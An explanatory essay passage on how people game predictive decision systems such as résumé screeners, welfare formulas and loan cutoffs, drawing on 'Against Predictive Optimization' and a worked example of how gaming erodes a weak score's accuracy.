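Lying is the clearest case of unethical gaming, because applicants don't need to see the scoring rule to know that inventing a salary is dishonest. Hidden text in a résumé is a harder case. An applicant who lists real skills in white text hasn't lied, but hiding them from human readers suggests that the applicant expected those readers to object. An employer that rejects every flagged résumé will also punish some applicants who didn't know the text was there and some whom the detector flagged by mistake.

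In Colombia, much of the blame lay with officials, who altered families' answers to win votes. Some families may never have known. Cancelling their insurance would have punished them for what the state's own agents did.

Institutions can also harm the innocent without accusing anyone. A robust cutoff makes a loan harder to get for every deserving applicant just below it, because other people game. Medicare's uniform cut takes money from insurers that report honestly. An institution may have no better option, but it should then attribute the harm to its own choice of proxy as well as to those who gamed it.

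### Whether to predict at all

Some critics conclude that institutions should not use such models. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. Algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend are an example. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential applications for closer study.

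"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven objections to systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. One is that these systems don't account for strategic behaviour. Others are that accurate predictions need not lead to good decisions, that the outcome in the data is often not what the institution cares about, and that people's futures are hard to predict by any method. The paper finds that the objections apply to all eight applications it examines and that redesign could not easily remove them. It argues that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

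If gaming is the only objection, defenders of complex models have a strong reply, because the alternatives are gamed too. Officials gamed Colombia's simple formula, and teachers gamed New York's hand-graded exams. People wrote flattering cover letters long before software read them. If an official replaces the model, applicants may just try to influence the official instead.

A trick that works on a model works every time, and at every institution that uses the same model. Human readers vary, which limits how far a single trick can spread but also makes decisions less consistent. The evidence in earlier sections doesn't show which effect matters more, because hardly any of it compares a model and a human decision-maker facing the same applicants.

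The reply is less convincing when gaming is combined with the objection about weak predictions. Suppose a score is much less informative than the one in the running example, so that applicants' chances of repaying range only from 0.4 to 0.6. If nobody games the score, a cutoff of 0.5 is right 55% of the time. If applicants can raise their scores by 0.1, all of them get in, and accuracy falls to 50%. The same amount of gaming lowers the accuracy of the stronger score in the running example by only one point, from 75% to 74%.

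A robust cutoff of 0.6 would bring the weak score's accuracy back to 55%, but every approved borrower would have to pay to reach the cutoff. Some real predictions are about this weak, such as those of income from phone data in the Kenyan experiment. A lender with money for half its applicants could draw lots instead. It would be right 50% of the time, and nobody would have a reason to spend money to look better.
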